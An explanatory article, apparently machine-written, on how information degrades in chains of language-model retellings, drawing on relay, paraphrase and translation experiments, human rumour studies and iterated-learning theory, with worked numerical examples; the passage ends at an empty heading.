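# Information distortion across chains of language-model retellings

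## What is a retelling chain, and how is its distortion measured?

In a retelling chain, or transmission chain, a language model rewrites a text and passes its version to the next model, which does the same, as in the children's game of telephone. Only the first model sees the original. Researchers use these chains to study how information changes when software passes it along many times before a person reads it. For example, one model might condense a news report, another rewrite it, and a third adapt it for a new audience. The method comes from psychology, where it began with people retelling folk tales.

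A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in response to input text called a prompt. The prompt is usually an instruction followed by some material to work on. A setting called temperature controls how random the word choice is, so the same prompt can produce different texts. An agent is a language model that carries out a task, often by using tools and exchanging text with other models.

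In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) started one set of chains with an invented 195-word news article about a $4.7 million renovation of three public libraries in a city called Riverside. In each chain, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash retold the article a hundred times, seeing only the previous version each time, and then wrote up the result for a human reader. One of the final texts, printed in the paper, has 67 words.

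| Source article | Final version |
|---|---|
| The City Council approved the project 6–3 | A 6–3 approval vote, with no mention of the council |
| Work starts in January, over a two-year project that ends by September 2026 | The project runs from January 2024 to September 2026 |
| 62% of residents support it, 27% oppose it, 11% are undecided | 62% public favourability |
| Library Director Susan Park calls it a turning point and estimates 35 new jobs | Absent |
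| Councilman Robert Tran, who voted against, calls the timeline unrealistic | A high probability of schedule delays |
| Tran points to a 2019 parks project that ran 40% over budget | Potential budget overruns of up to 40% |

Much of this is omission, but some details were also changed or added. The final version gives January 2024 as the start of work, but the source gives no year, and that date does not fit the source's two-year span. The 40% figure described a past parks project in the source, but it has become a forecast for the libraries. Tran's objection now appears without Tran's name and reads as a fact about the project. Someone who saw only the final version could not tell these changes from the details that came through intact, such as the cost.

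### The experiments with people

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett devised the method and published his results in 1932. *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) describes the procedure. A first participant reads or hears some material and later recalls it, a second reads that recollection and later recalls it, and so on. Researchers usually run several chains in parallel from the same original, which helps to separate a general tendency from one person's error.

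Bartlett's material ranged from Native American folk tales to descriptions of sporting events. It became much shorter along the chains and lost many details but kept its gist. His English participants also dropped supernatural elements that made no sense to them, or replaced those elements with more familiar events. He concluded that people remember mostly by reconstruction, keeping an overall impression and rebuilding the rest from what they already know. The folk tales were retold more accurately than anything else he tried, and he thought this was because people already know how such a story goes.

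In *The Basic Psychology of Rumor*, Allport and Postman (1945) measured how much detail is lost in retelling. Someone described a picture in about twenty details to the first of six or seven volunteers, and each volunteer then repeated the description to the next as accurately as possible. In 11 of these experiments, about 70% of the details disappeared within five or six retellings, with the steepest loss at the start. Later the account became so short that people could repeat it almost by rote, and the last two versions in a series resembled each other more than any earlier pair.

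Allport and Postman called this shortening leveling. They called the extra weight that falls on the few remaining details sharpening. Their third term, assimilation, described the pull of the listener's habits and expectations, which turned a Red Cross truck full of explosives into one with medical supplies and kilometres on a signpost into miles. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what’s the fuss about* describes a later experiment by Mesoudi and Whiten that showed the same process with an ordinary story. Opening a door and sitting at a table became entering a restaurant, and then going to a restaurant, a phrase that was not in the original description.

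It is less clear how well these results describe life outside the laboratory. Allport and Postman listed five differences between their set-up and real rumour, and expected four to make laboratory rumours more accurate than real ones. Schachter and Burdick (1955), in *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, planted a rumour outside the laboratory and found no distortion. Another objection is that people often learn from several sources, while a chain allows only one. The 2024 review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* accepts this, but defends the straight chain as a simplification that lets researchers isolate the effect of one variable. It also cites an experiment in which learning once from each of two people gave better transmission than learning twice from the same person.

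People in Bartlett's chains had to work from memory, whereas a language model has the whole previous version in its prompt and could in principle copy it word for word. Any information the model loses is therefore lost in the rewriting, and how much it loses depends partly on what the instruction asks for.

### The chain as a formula

Ghafouri and Ferrara write a single retelling as

$$s_{t+1} \sim T(s_t \mid C)$$

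where $s_t$ is the text after $t$ retellings, $C$ is an instruction that stays the same throughout, and $T$ is the model. The sign $\sim$ marks a random draw: the model, the instruction and the current text together determine how probable each possible next text is, and chance picks one of them. A complete chain is the sequence $(s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N)$, with $s_0$ as the source text.

The formula has no other inputs. The model keeps no record of earlier steps, so only the current text carries information forward. Once a retelling omits the 35 jobs, later steps can restore them only by guessing. Because every step involves chance, researchers need many runs from the same source to see which changes recur.

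Ghafouri and Ferrara used the same set-up for all five of their studies, which covered facts, expressed certainty, multiple viewpoints, political arguments and emotion. They ran Gemini 3.0 Flash at its default temperature of 1. Each condition had 100 independent chains of 100 retellings, and each retelling was a fresh call to the model. They told the model that the information came from an AI agent and asked it to share "the important parts" with the next AI agent, replying with only the message.

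After the hundredth retelling, the model received a different instruction, to write one version for a human reader. This step tested whether lost information would reappear when the audience changed. For the library article it did not, and the average number of tracked items present, out of 26, was 8.7 before this step and 8.8 after it.

The relay instruction asks for the important parts, which allows the model to leave things out, and the chain repeats that instruction a hundred times. A model that drops the 11% of residents who are undecided has arguably followed the instruction. The results describe one model under one instruction and are not a general measure of how faithfully language models can reproduce a text.

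### Four designs

Other experiments use a stricter task, the paraphrase chain, in which the model must restate the text and keep its meaning, so any lost fact counts as a failure to follow the instruction. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran such chains for 50 steps, starting from 20 human-written texts with five runs per text. For comparison, they also told models to take inspiration from a text or to continue it, tasks whose purpose is to produce new content.

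Ghafouri and Ferrara's relay chain falls between these extremes because it mixes retelling with selection, so its results on omission are hard to compare directly with those of a paraphrase chain.

Translation chains send a text into another language and back. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) did this between English and either French or Thai, sometimes with two models sharing the work, and also built longer chains with several languages and models. A translator is supposed to keep all the content, and each English version can be compared directly with the source. But if the second language does not mark a distinction that English marks, the next translator has to guess.

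The fourth design is closest to how agents work together. An agent partway through a job writes a handoff note, a short text about what it has learned or done, and its successor continues the job. The successor may also be able to open files or run programs, so the note may not be its only source of information about the earlier work. A missing detail may do no harm or may ruin the job, depending on whether the next agent needs it. The experimenter therefore has to examine the work itself, because comparing the wording of successive notes would not show whether the omission mattered.

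None of these designs alters the model, so they differ from the better-known problem that arises when developers train each new model on the previous one's output. Perez and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, note that such series sometimes collapse towards the most likely outputs and lose the rare ones. This damage lies in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and can affect anything the model writes afterwards. A retelling chain leaves the parameters fixed, so the losses that built up along the chain disappear if the last model receives the source text.

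### What the measures catch and what they miss

The most direct way to measure distortion is with a checklist. Before running the chains, Ghafouri and Ferrara marked 26 elements in the library article, in 12 categories that include names, dates and hedges (wording such as "likely to increase" that limits how strongly a claim is made). Retention is the share of these elements still present after a given number of retellings, and half-life is the number of retellings after which half the elements of a given kind are gone. On average, 8.8 elements (34%) remained at step 100, and most of the loss had occurred by step 20. Allport and Postman found a seemingly faster loss in people, 70% in five or six retellings, but they used spoken descriptions of a picture, which are too different from written news to rank people against models.

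A checklist shows whether an item is present but reveals little about whether its meaning has changed. A hand count of the printed library text finds about ten of the 26 elements, including "40%" and "January", but both now appear in claims that the source never made. The count also leaves out additions. In one of the emotion studies, a short post announced a move to Seattle for a job at a tech company and gave March 15 as the writer's last day in the old job. The printed final version turns March 15 into a start date and adds a search for housing in three named areas, close to a light rail line.

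These examples weaken Ghafouri and Ferrara's conclusion that their chains delete content and do not replace it, which they base on the library texts shrinking to about 50 words while staying similar in meaning to the original. Such a text could still contain a false date or a misplaced percentage. Deletion seems to account for most of the change in the library article, but the printed texts also contain invented details.

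The choice of search terms can also produce a result by itself. Ghafouri and Ferrara used eight terms to track each of four arguments in texts on whether a university should host a controversial speaker. The free-speech list includes both "free expression" and "expression", and the safety list includes both "physical safety" and "safety", so a single use of either longer phrase counts twice. A bare mention of educational value or reputation counts once. One final text printed in the paper does little more than name the four considerations, yet it would score 0.25 for each of the two arguments the study classes as strong and 0.125 for each of the two it classes as weak. That gap of 0.125 is close to the average gap of 0.133 that the paper reports for this topic. One text does not establish that the others were similar, but I would not rely on the reported gap without checking it with another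 measure.

Embedding similarity compares texts without using lists of words. A model converts each text into a long row of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar rows. A standard way to compare two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For the library article, similarity to the source was still about 0.78 at the end of the chain, when about two thirds of the elements had vanished. The score stayed high because such scores depend heavily on topic, and the shortened text was still about library renovation in Riverside. A score of 0.78 does not mean that 78% of the information survived, and it would be easier to interpret next to the score of an unrelated article about another city's libraries.

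*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) uses a score of this type to measure fidelity in 15-step chains that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, produced from 20 source texts. A retelling can still score high after losing most of the figures and names. The statistical analysis is more careful. It gives each chain its own baseline because successive texts in a chain depend on one another, so 15 steps are not 15 independent observations.

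Perez and colleagues used automatic tools to measure toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. These measures detect changes in tone and style, but a chain could change every number in a text and barely affect any of the four.

Fact-by-fact checking takes more work. It splits a text into short statements and compares each with another text. Looking for the source's statements in the retelling reveals omissions, while looking for the retelling's statements in the source reveals inventions and would catch both the January 2024 date and the 40% forecast. A person or another model has to split the text and judge the statements, and either will make some errors. The method can still miss a loss of balance, because a retelling may contain only true statements while keeping every objection to a project and dropping every argument in its favour.

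For qualities that no checklist covers, such as emotional intensity, researchers often have a separate model act as a judge and rate each text. Ghafouri and Ferrara used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to rate their emotional posts, but its ratings were not very consistent. The second most intense post averaged 4.10 on a seven-point scale when they tested the judge beforehand, and 5.05 at the start of the main experiment, before any retelling. The three-point fall they report for the most intense posts is well above that 0.95-point difference, but the 0.85-point fall they report for the medium post is below it. The form of the question can matter as much as the consistency of the ratings. When the judge had to name the main emotion in a post, it could choose anger, anxiety, joy, hope or disgust but not neutral, so even a text with hardly any feeling left had to be assigned one of the five.

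## Why do small changes add up in one direction?

Changes add up along a chain when one kind of change is more likely than its opposite. An invented example shows the mechanism. Suppose one claim in a text either carries a hedge, such as "likely", or does not. If the hedge is there, the next model drops it with probability 0.3. If it is missing, the next model adds one with probability 0.05. With $h_t$ as the share of chains that have the hedge after $t$ retellings,

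$$h_{t+1} = 0.7\,h_t + 0.05\,(1-h_t) = 0.05 + 0.65\,h_t$$

The share stops changing when losses equal gains. That happens when $0.3h = 0.05(1-h)$, which gives $h = 1/7$, or about 14%. Each retelling cuts the distance to that value by 35%, so the starting share soon has little effect.

| Retellings | Share with the hedge if every source has it | Share with the hedge if no source has it |
|---|---|---|
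| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 70% | 5% |
| 3 | 38% | 10% |
| 5 | 24% | 13% |
| 10 | 15% | 14% |

Single chains never settle. They go on losing and regaining the hedge, and only the share across many chains is stable.

The final share depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, and the sum determines how quickly the chain approaches it. A more reliable model that drops the hedge with probability 0.03 and adds it with probability 0.005 also ends at 1/7, but it takes about 19 retellings to get halfway there, while the first model takes fewer than two. Someone who tested the more reliable model on a single retelling would see it drop 3% of hedges and might reasonably call that harmless.

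Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, give the same formula for a choice between two languages and the cases in which the starting state keeps its influence. If neither change ever happens, every text stays as it began. If the text changes at every step, it alternates between the two states, so its current state depends on the starting state and on whether the number of steps is odd or even.

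A lost hedge is easy to add back because "likely" suits many sentences, but a specific figure, such as the 35 jobs in the library article, is almost impossible to add back by chance. If each retelling has a 0.3 probability of dropping the figure and none adds it back, the share of chains that still include it halves about every two retellings and falls toward zero.

These probabilities vary in real chains. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's library chains, 34% of the elements remained after 100 retellings, and most of the loss had occurred by step 20. A constant drop probability of about 1.1% per retelling would produce the same final figure but leave 81% of the elements at step 20. Some elements must therefore be much more likely to be dropped than others, or the model must cut less once a text is short.

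### Iterated learning

One explanation for the imbalance in the hedge example comes from research on how languages change. In iterated learning, each person learns a language from someone who learned it the same way. Griffiths and Kalish studied a simple version in which a learner sees data, chooses a hypothesis about what produced it, and uses that hypothesis to produce new data for the next learner.

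Their learners follow Bayes' rule. Each starts with a prior, $P(h)$, which gives the probability of every hypothesis before any data arrive. After seeing data $d$, the learner updates to the posterior

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

where $P(d \mid h)$ is the probability of the data if hypothesis $h$ is true. Griffiths and Kalish advise against reading the prior as a conscious belief or an inborn rule. It stands for how much evidence a learner needs before adopting a hypothesis, and anything that affects this is part of it, including earlier experience and limits on memory.

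They proved that if each learner picks a hypothesis at random according to its posterior probability, the chain converges to the prior. The key step is short. Suppose the learners' hypotheses already occur in the proportions of the prior. The share of learners who hold $h$ at the next step is then

$$\sum_d P(h \mid d)\,P(d) = \sum_d P(d \mid h)\,P(h) = P(h)$$

because the probabilities $P(d \mid h)$ add up to 1. The proportions do not change, and a chain that starts from any other proportions moves towards them, apart from exceptions like those in the hedge example. Intuitively, the first data enter the chain once, whereas the prior affects every step.

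In a second invented example, learners must judge from one sentence whether a research finding is firm or tentative, and then write a sentence of their own. Their prior is 80% for firm and 20% for tentative. Each sentence conveys its writer's view 90% of the time and the opposite view 10% of the time.

By Bayes' rule, a learner adopts the tentative view with probability 0.69 after reading a tentative sentence and 0.03 after reading a firm one. If the first writer holds the tentative view, 23% of chains still hold it after five learners, and the share approaches the prior of 20% as the chains grow longer. Clearer writing only slows this decline. If 1% of sentences mislead, 79% of chains are still tentative after five learners, but the share eventually falls to the same 20%.

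The result changes if learners always choose the most probable hypothesis. Griffiths and Kalish found that the outcome then depends on how much information passes between learners as well as on the prior. In the example with 10% misleading sentences, such learners believe whatever they read, so the chains end up evenly split and the prior has no effect. If 30% of sentences mislead, a tentative sentence cannot outweigh the prior, so every learner concludes that the finding is firm and the minority view disappears.

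The proof also assumes that all learners share the same prior, know how their predecessors produce data, and see only those data. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Iterated Learning*, it is still an open question what happens in communities whose members have different biases.

Experiments suggest that small changes can add up in one direction even when the learners are not perfect reasoners. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes a 2007 study by Kalish and colleagues in which people learned how one quantity depends on another and passed on what they had learned to the next person. Whatever relationship a chain started with, within one to four learners it became a straight line on which both quantities rise together. The paper also cites work that found similar behaviour in learners that do not use Bayes' rule.

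How fast a chain loses information depends on how much each learner sees. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) reports that when lessons have a fixed length, a simple model of language evolution stops learning anything new after a number of rounds that grows only as $\log n \log\log n$, where $n$ is the number of possible hypotheses. Raising $n$ from a thousand to a million multiplies that number of rounds by less than three. In retelling chains the lessons often get shorter, as the library article did when it shrank from 195 words to about 50, so later models have even less evidence to counter their prior expectations.

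Ren, Guo and colleagues applied the theory to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024). A model's prior comes from its training and from the instruction in its prompt, and the previous model's output is the data. They argue that a model given examples behaves roughly as if it first chose the most probable hypothesis and then wrote according to it. They conclude that over many rounds the chain settles on a single hypothesis that the prior favours. The example with 10% misleading sentences does not settle in this way, so the conclusion must hold only under further conditions.

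They tested the theory with a puzzle in which certain objects switch on a light. Each model received three examples, wrote a rule for which objects work, and used it to make examples for the next model. They ran versions of the test on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x7B, and report that the results support their predictions. They also add a phase between learning and teaching, in which a task or outside feedback rules out unsuitable hypotheses. The chain can then drift only towards a remaining hypothesis that the models favour.

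This theory fits a retelling chain only loosely, because a model that rewrites a news article is given the facts and does not have to infer a rule from examples. The theory fits best where the instruction leaves choices open, such as how short the new version should be, how confident it should sound and which details count as important. The model has to rely on its expectations to make these choices, and those expectations are the same at every step if the same model is used throughout.

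*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses chains to reveal a model's priors, but warns that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect drift in a consistent direction, but no formula for how far a particular article will drift.

### Why later steps cannot repair the loss

Drift would matter less if a later model could undo it. A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, limits how far this is possible. It uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. If each text depends only on the one before it, then

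$$I(s_0; s_{t+1}) \le I(s_0; s_t)$$

where $I(s_0; s_t)$ is the information that the text after $t$ retellings contains about the source. Rewriting can preserve this information or reduce it, but cannot increase it, however capable the model is.

The hedge example shows how quickly information about the source can disappear. Suppose half of all source texts have the hedge, so knowing whether a given source has it provides one bit of information. The text retains 0.37 bits of this after one retelling, about 0.016 after five, and about 0.0003 after ten. By then, 15% of the texts still contain a hedge, but finding one raises the probability that the source was hedged only from 50% to 52%.

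The inequality does not make loss inevitable, since a model that copies its input word for word loses nothing. It also allows a model to fill in facts it knows from training. If a retelling drops the name of France's capital, the next model can supply Paris because it can predict the name without the source. Its training doesn't help it restore the 6–3 council vote in an invented city.

The limit no longer applies once a model can open the source again, because its text then depends on more than the previous version.

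### Perez and colleagues' experiment

Iterated learning and the hedge example both imply that texts with different starting points should become more alike. Perez and colleagues tested this prediction on a large scale. They call the value that texts converge towards an attractor, a term from research on human culture. Their definition doesn't assume that language models have priors in the way people do.

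The researchers used six models: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Llama 3 8B and 70B from Meta, and Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B from Mistral. They chose 20 source texts (five scientific abstracts, ten news articles and five social media comments) that varied widely in the properties they planned to measure. Each model ran five chains per text under each of the three instructions (rephrasing, inspiration and continuation). This produced 1,800 chains of 50 steps, or 90,000 retellings.

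Software measured four properties of each text. A classifier estimated the probability that the text was toxic (rude or disrespectful), and a word-based tool scored its positivity from −1 to 1. The Gunning fog index used sentence length and the share of long words to estimate how many years of schooling a reader would need. The fourth property was length in characters.

One source text was an angry comment, ending in a string of insults, to someone who had mocked the writer's service in Vietnam. After 50 steps of rephrasing, GPT-3.5 had turned it into a calm note ending a friendship over a lack of empathy. The inspiration chain finished with a short essay on authentic relationships, and the continuation chain finished with a loving tribute to a dead friend. All three endings are gentler than the source, but only the rephrased one is still about the quarrel.

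The researchers compared the properties of the texts after one retelling with those at every later step, to see whether the later steps added to the first change. In most conditions the difference grew, though less often for rephrasing. Their statistical test treats 100 texts as separate observations even though five come from each source, so it probably overstates how certain these differences are. For one source text, chains of Mistral 7B were less toxic than chains of Llama 3 8B after the first step but more toxic by the ninth. Someone comparing single outputs to find the less toxic model for a long chain would therefore have chosen the wrong one.

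### How they measured attractors

For each property, model and instruction, Perez and colleagues plotted the value at step 50 against the value in the source text and fitted a straight line:

$$\text{final} = I + s \times \text{initial}$$

Here $I$ is the intercept and $s$ the slope. They then assumed that another 50 steps would follow the same line, with the final value as the new starting value. The attractor's position $x^*$ is the value that this operation leaves unchanged, so $x^* = I + s x^*$, and therefore

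$$x^* = \frac{I}{1-s}$$

After $k$ blocks of 50 steps, a text that began at $x_0$ is at

$$x_k = x^* + s^k (x_0 - x^*)$$

If $s$ lies between −1 and 1, the distance to $x^*$ shrinks with every block. Strength is defined as $1-s$. A strength of 0 means that differences between source texts are fully preserved, and a strength of 1 means that the source has no influence on the final value.

Suppose the fitted line for positivity has $I = 0.3$ and $s = 0.4$. The position is then $0.3/0.6 = 0.5$ and the strength is 0.6. A gloomy text that starts at −0.6 reaches 0.06 after 50 steps and 0.32 after 100. A cheerful text that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.66 after 50 steps and 0.56 after 100. The hedge example has the same form, with $I = 0.05$ and $s = 0.65$ for a single retelling, and the formula again gives a position of 1/7.

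These strengths apply to blocks of 50 retellings. If each retelling removed the same share of the remaining distance, a strength of 0.6 over 50 retellings would mean a share of only 1.8%. Over ten retellings, the same strength would mean 8.8%, so strengths from chains of different lengths are not comparable.

### What changed the attractors

All 72 combinations of property, model and instruction gave a line whose slope implies convergence. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. The difference between continuing and rephrasing was 0.22 to 0.42 on the 0-to-1 scale (a 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability under the statistical model).

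These instructions differ in more than how much freedom they give, so the researchers also asked Llama 3 8B for new versions with changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". The more change they allowed, the stronger the attraction was for every property except length. This fits the idea that a model's default tendencies shape the text wherever the instruction leaves room.

Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and it quickly settled near zero in every condition. Its attractors were stronger than those for length by 0.24 to 0.47. But only the five social media comments were chosen for their range of toxicity, and the abstracts and news articles probably started close to zero, so this finding may depend on a few texts.

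Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o-mini had weaker attractors than GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B shortened texts on average, while Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini lengthened them. When Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B took turns in one chain, the attractor was often, but not always, between those of the two models on their own.

The statistical comparison of attractor positions is informative for positivity, where Llama 3 8B settled lower than four of the other models, but nearly useless for length and difficulty. The researchers assumed at the outset that two models' positions would almost always lie within 2.8 units of each other, and the resulting intervals for length and difficulty are about as wide as that assumption alone would produce. They measured length in characters, so 2.8 units is less than a short word.

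Raising the temperature of Llama 3 8B strengthened attraction in the rephrasing and inspiration tasks, but not in the continuation task. Perez and colleagues suggest that more randomness loosens the constraints of a strict instruction, while an open instruction has few constraints to loosen. Randomness can therefore give a model's habits more influence, as well as scattering texts around their starting values.

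The researchers compared Mixtral and Llama 3 70B with versions that had not undergone fine-tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Retellings by the fine-tuned models settled on shorter and more difficult texts, but the levels of toxicity and positivity where they settled hardly changed. Fine-tuning made the pull toward the settling level stronger for toxicity and weaker for difficulty. The researchers tentatively suggest that this is because people broadly agree in disliking toxic text, so fine-tuning pushes all outputs the same way, whereas their preferences about difficulty vary.

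The main results held when the researchers reworded the instructions in five ways and when they used 100 source texts, but they ran both checks only on Llama 3 8B. All six models date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have released several generations since. Attraction was weaker in Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o-mini, but two models are too few to show that newer models drift less. The study did not cover expressed certainty or political framing, which later experiments measured directly.

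### Does a fitted line show a real attractor?

A slope below 1 does not by itself show that texts converge on an attractor. Suppose a model ignored its input and produced texts of random length between 100 and 900 characters. The fitted line would be flat, giving an attractor position of 500 and a strength of 1, the highest possible value, even though the lengths had not converged. Convergence also requires the final values to lie close together, as the toxicity scores do.

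Noisy measurement can also lower the slope. If a tool's positivity scores depend partly on incidental word choices, a careful paraphrase will change some scores without changing the tone. Texts with unusually high or low scores will then tend to score closer to the average the next time, so the line will indicate mild attraction where none exists.

A straight line also allows for only one attractor. With both Llama models, positivity scores gathered around two values, and a single line can place the supposed attractor between them, where few texts end up. A line can't represent sudden jumps either. In one continuation chain, a Mistral 7B text about making the board game xiangqi accessible went from 12 hashtags to 283 in a single step. By step 45 the chain produced only hashtags and short descriptions. The researchers removed such hashtags before the main analysis and discuss the episode separately.

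The researchers checked their predictions against later data. They fitted new lines to the first ten steps of each chain, calculated the attractor positions, and compared these with the texts at step 50. The distributions had moved towards the predicted positions, so early behaviour seems to indicate the direction of later drift. But the researchers judged the match by eye and reported no figure for the size of the errors, so the check supports the predicted direction more strongly than the exact attractor positions.

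Even a well-supported attractor describes only one property of a text. The calm note, the essay and the tribute that came from the angry comment could all have toxicity near zero while sharing almost no content.

### Paraphrases that alternate

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* that paraphrase chains often alternate between two wordings. They had eight models paraphrase each of 1,000 English sentences 15 times in succession. In one example, GPT-4o-mini started from a sentence about a Senate rule that keeps 51 senators from "steamrolling the opposition". By the seventh paraphrase, the rule was a "safeguard" against "dominating the minority". In the eighth, it was a "protection" against "overpowering the minority". The ninth matched the seventh except for one added word.

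To measure this, Wang and colleagues compared each text with the one two steps earlier, using edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, scaled from 0 to 1. Their score is 1 minus the average distance, so a perfect two-step cycle scores 1. In English, Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, 0.86. The researchers also report a particularly strong cycle in the larger Qwen2.5-72B. A chain that kept repeating one sentence would also score 1, so the evidence for alternation comes from comparing all the steps with one another, which shows that the even-numbered versions resemble each other and so do the odd-numbered ones.

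The researchers attribute this to paraphrasing being reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B. The model has to change the current wording, and the previous wording is often the most likely alternative. Polishing a text and translating it back and forth are also roughly reversible, and both produced similar cycles. When the researchers also showed the model the previous version and asked for a version different from both, the cycle grew to three steps.

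The cycles persisted when the researchers raised the temperature, switched at random between four instructions, or alternated between four models. Replacing 5% of the words with synonyms after each step lowered the average score only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. Altering the text in this way comes closer to a direct test of an attractor than fitting a line does, because it shows whether a chain returns after a disturbance.

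The procedure causes part of the effect. At each step the model generated ten candidates, and the researchers kept the most probable one, which favours familiar wording. Choosing a candidate at random instead weakened the cycles. Ordinary chains, where each model writes a single version, may therefore alternate less.

A cycle in wording can look like a fixed point in Perez and colleagues' data, because two alternating versions may have almost the same length and tone. A cycle can also limit further distortion, since a chain that only alternates between two versions keeps whatever both contain. Wang and colleagues found that models with stronger cycles tended to preserve more of the original meaning. In the Senate example, the ninth paraphrase still included the 51 senators but not the steamrolling.

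## Which facts, numbers and qualifications survive?

In the library chains, the city's name survived every time, but half or more of the percentages, quotations and hedges disappeared within three retellings. After 100 retellings, an average of 8.8 of the 26 elements remained, in about 50 words. The final texts were much shorter than the source but at least as dense in detail, with roughly one element for every six words, compared with the source's one for every seven or eight.

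Ghafouri and Ferrara give exact survival rates for four of their 12 categories of element and ranges for the rest.

| Kind of element | Examples from the article | Still present after 100 retellings | Half-life in retellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Riverside | 100% | Over 100 |
| Organisation | City Council | 50% | Over 100 |
| Money and quantities | $4.7 million, 12,000 square feet, 35 jobs | Over 50% | Over 100 |
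| Dates | September 2026, Tuesday | 35% | 7 to 57 |
| Vote count | 6–3 | 30% | 7 to 57 |
| People | Susan Park, Robert Tran | 25–50% | 7 to 57 |
| Percentages, quotations, duration | 62%, "turning point", two years | Under 25% | 1 to 3 |
| Claims and hedges | The timeline is unrealistic, "likely to increase" | Under 25% | 1 |

A half-life of one means that the first retelling alone removed about half of the claims and hedges. Later retellings mainly remove what is left.

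### Why the loss levels off

After the first 20 retellings the average stayed close to nine elements, a pattern that a single constant loss rate cannot produce.

Suppose instead that the model never drops nine of the elements and drops each of the other 17 with probability 0.2 per step. The expected number after $t$ retellings is then

$$N_t = 9 + 17 \times 0.8^t$$

| Retellings | One constant loss rate | Nine safe elements, 17 fragile ones |
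|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 26 |
| 1 | 25.7 | 22.6 |
| 5 | 24.7 | 14.6 |
| 10 | 23.4 | 10.8 |
| 20 | 21.0 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

The mixture fits the reported pattern far better. The 0.2 is invented, and a mixture with several degrees of fragility would fit too.

Dates, people and the vote count also were not lost at a constant rate. If they had been, a category with a half-life of seven retellings would be down to 0.005% after 100, but every category in this group kept at least 25%. Elements of the same kind must therefore have differed in how easily they were lost, or must have become harder to lose as the chain went on. For example, the final version printed in the paper still includes "September 2026" and "January" but not "Tuesday" or "2019".

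The model may also cut less once a text is short. This can't be the whole explanation, because every kind of element would then have survived about equally often, and they did not. But fragility could determine which details go first, and length when the cutting stops. One could separate the two effects by restoring the 11% of undecided residents to a finished 50-word version and continuing the chain, a test Ghafouri and Ferrara do not report. If the figure vanished at once, it would be fragile regardless of the surrounding text. If it stayed, the model had probably dropped it earlier because the longer text contained so much else.

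### How far the ranking can be trusted

These results all come from one article and one model. The 100 chains show fairly precisely how often Gemini kept "City Council" in this article (50%, give or take about ten percentage points), but not how often it would keep other organisations in other articles. Five of the 12 categories (place, organisation, money, vote count and duration) contain a single element, so each of their survival rates describes only one phrase. "Riverside" also had an unusual advantage, because the whole story is about that city and the printed final version uses the name in the project's title. The name of a town mentioned in passing might survive no more often than "Robert Tran".

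The kind of element is also confounded with its position in the article. The opening paragraph contains the city, the council, the cost, the three libraries and the vote, whereas all four percentages and both hedges are in the third and fourth paragraphs. News writers usually put the main points first, and a model that has learned this pattern might keep the opening of any article, whatever it contained.

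A fact's position in the article does not fully explain whether it survives. The two-year duration is in the first sentence, yet its half-life was three retellings at most, while the figure of 12,000 square feet comes later and still appears in the printed final version. But the duration may have been easy to drop because the start and end dates imply it. A stronger experiment would use many articles and move the same facts to different places in each.

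The instruction to share "the important parts" affects which details are lost first as well as how many are lost. A model told to pass on who said what would presumably keep Tran's name for longer. The ranking is best read as showing what Gemini selects as important in a local news story. I expect the broad contrast between headline facts and supporting detail to hold up better than the exact order.

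### Claims that outlive their hedges

A hedge is often a single word that a model can remove and still have a complete sentence on the same subject, as when "the budget is likely to increase" becomes "the budget will increase". A hedge is lost whenever the model deletes the claim it qualifies, but it can also be lost while the claim stays.

Suppose each retelling has a 5% chance of dropping a claim and a 30% chance of dropping the hedge from a claim that survives, and later retellings never restore what was lost. After five retellings, 64% of chains would have the claim without its hedge, so their readers would see a firm statement where the source made a hedged one. Another 13% would still have the claim with its hedge, and 23% would have lost the claim entirely.

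Ghafouri and Ferrara infer that their chains produced "certainty inflation", in which a claim survives but loses its hedge. They base this on the rapid loss of hedges and the survival of many of the facts that the hedges qualified. Their figures do not establish it, because claims had the same half-life as hedges. Many hedges may have disappeared along with the claims they qualified, which would lose information without creating false certainty. Settling the question would require counting how many of the surviving claims had lost their hedges, and the paper does not report that count.

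The study tracked only two hedges, "likely to increase" and "acknowledged concerns", and the second mostly reports what the mayor said. The printed final version describes the budget risk as "potential" overruns, so a new hedge replaced the old one. When the researchers ran chains on texts written with different degrees of confidence, the most assertive texts became more cautious.

Counting hedges from a list of phrases can mislead when a retelling replaces one hedge with another. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) compared transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos with shortened versions. Shortening tended to remove conversational hedges, while formal ones became slightly more frequent, and hedging fell overall. A researcher who counted only formal hedges would have concluded that shortening increased hedging.

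### Missing details and wrong ones

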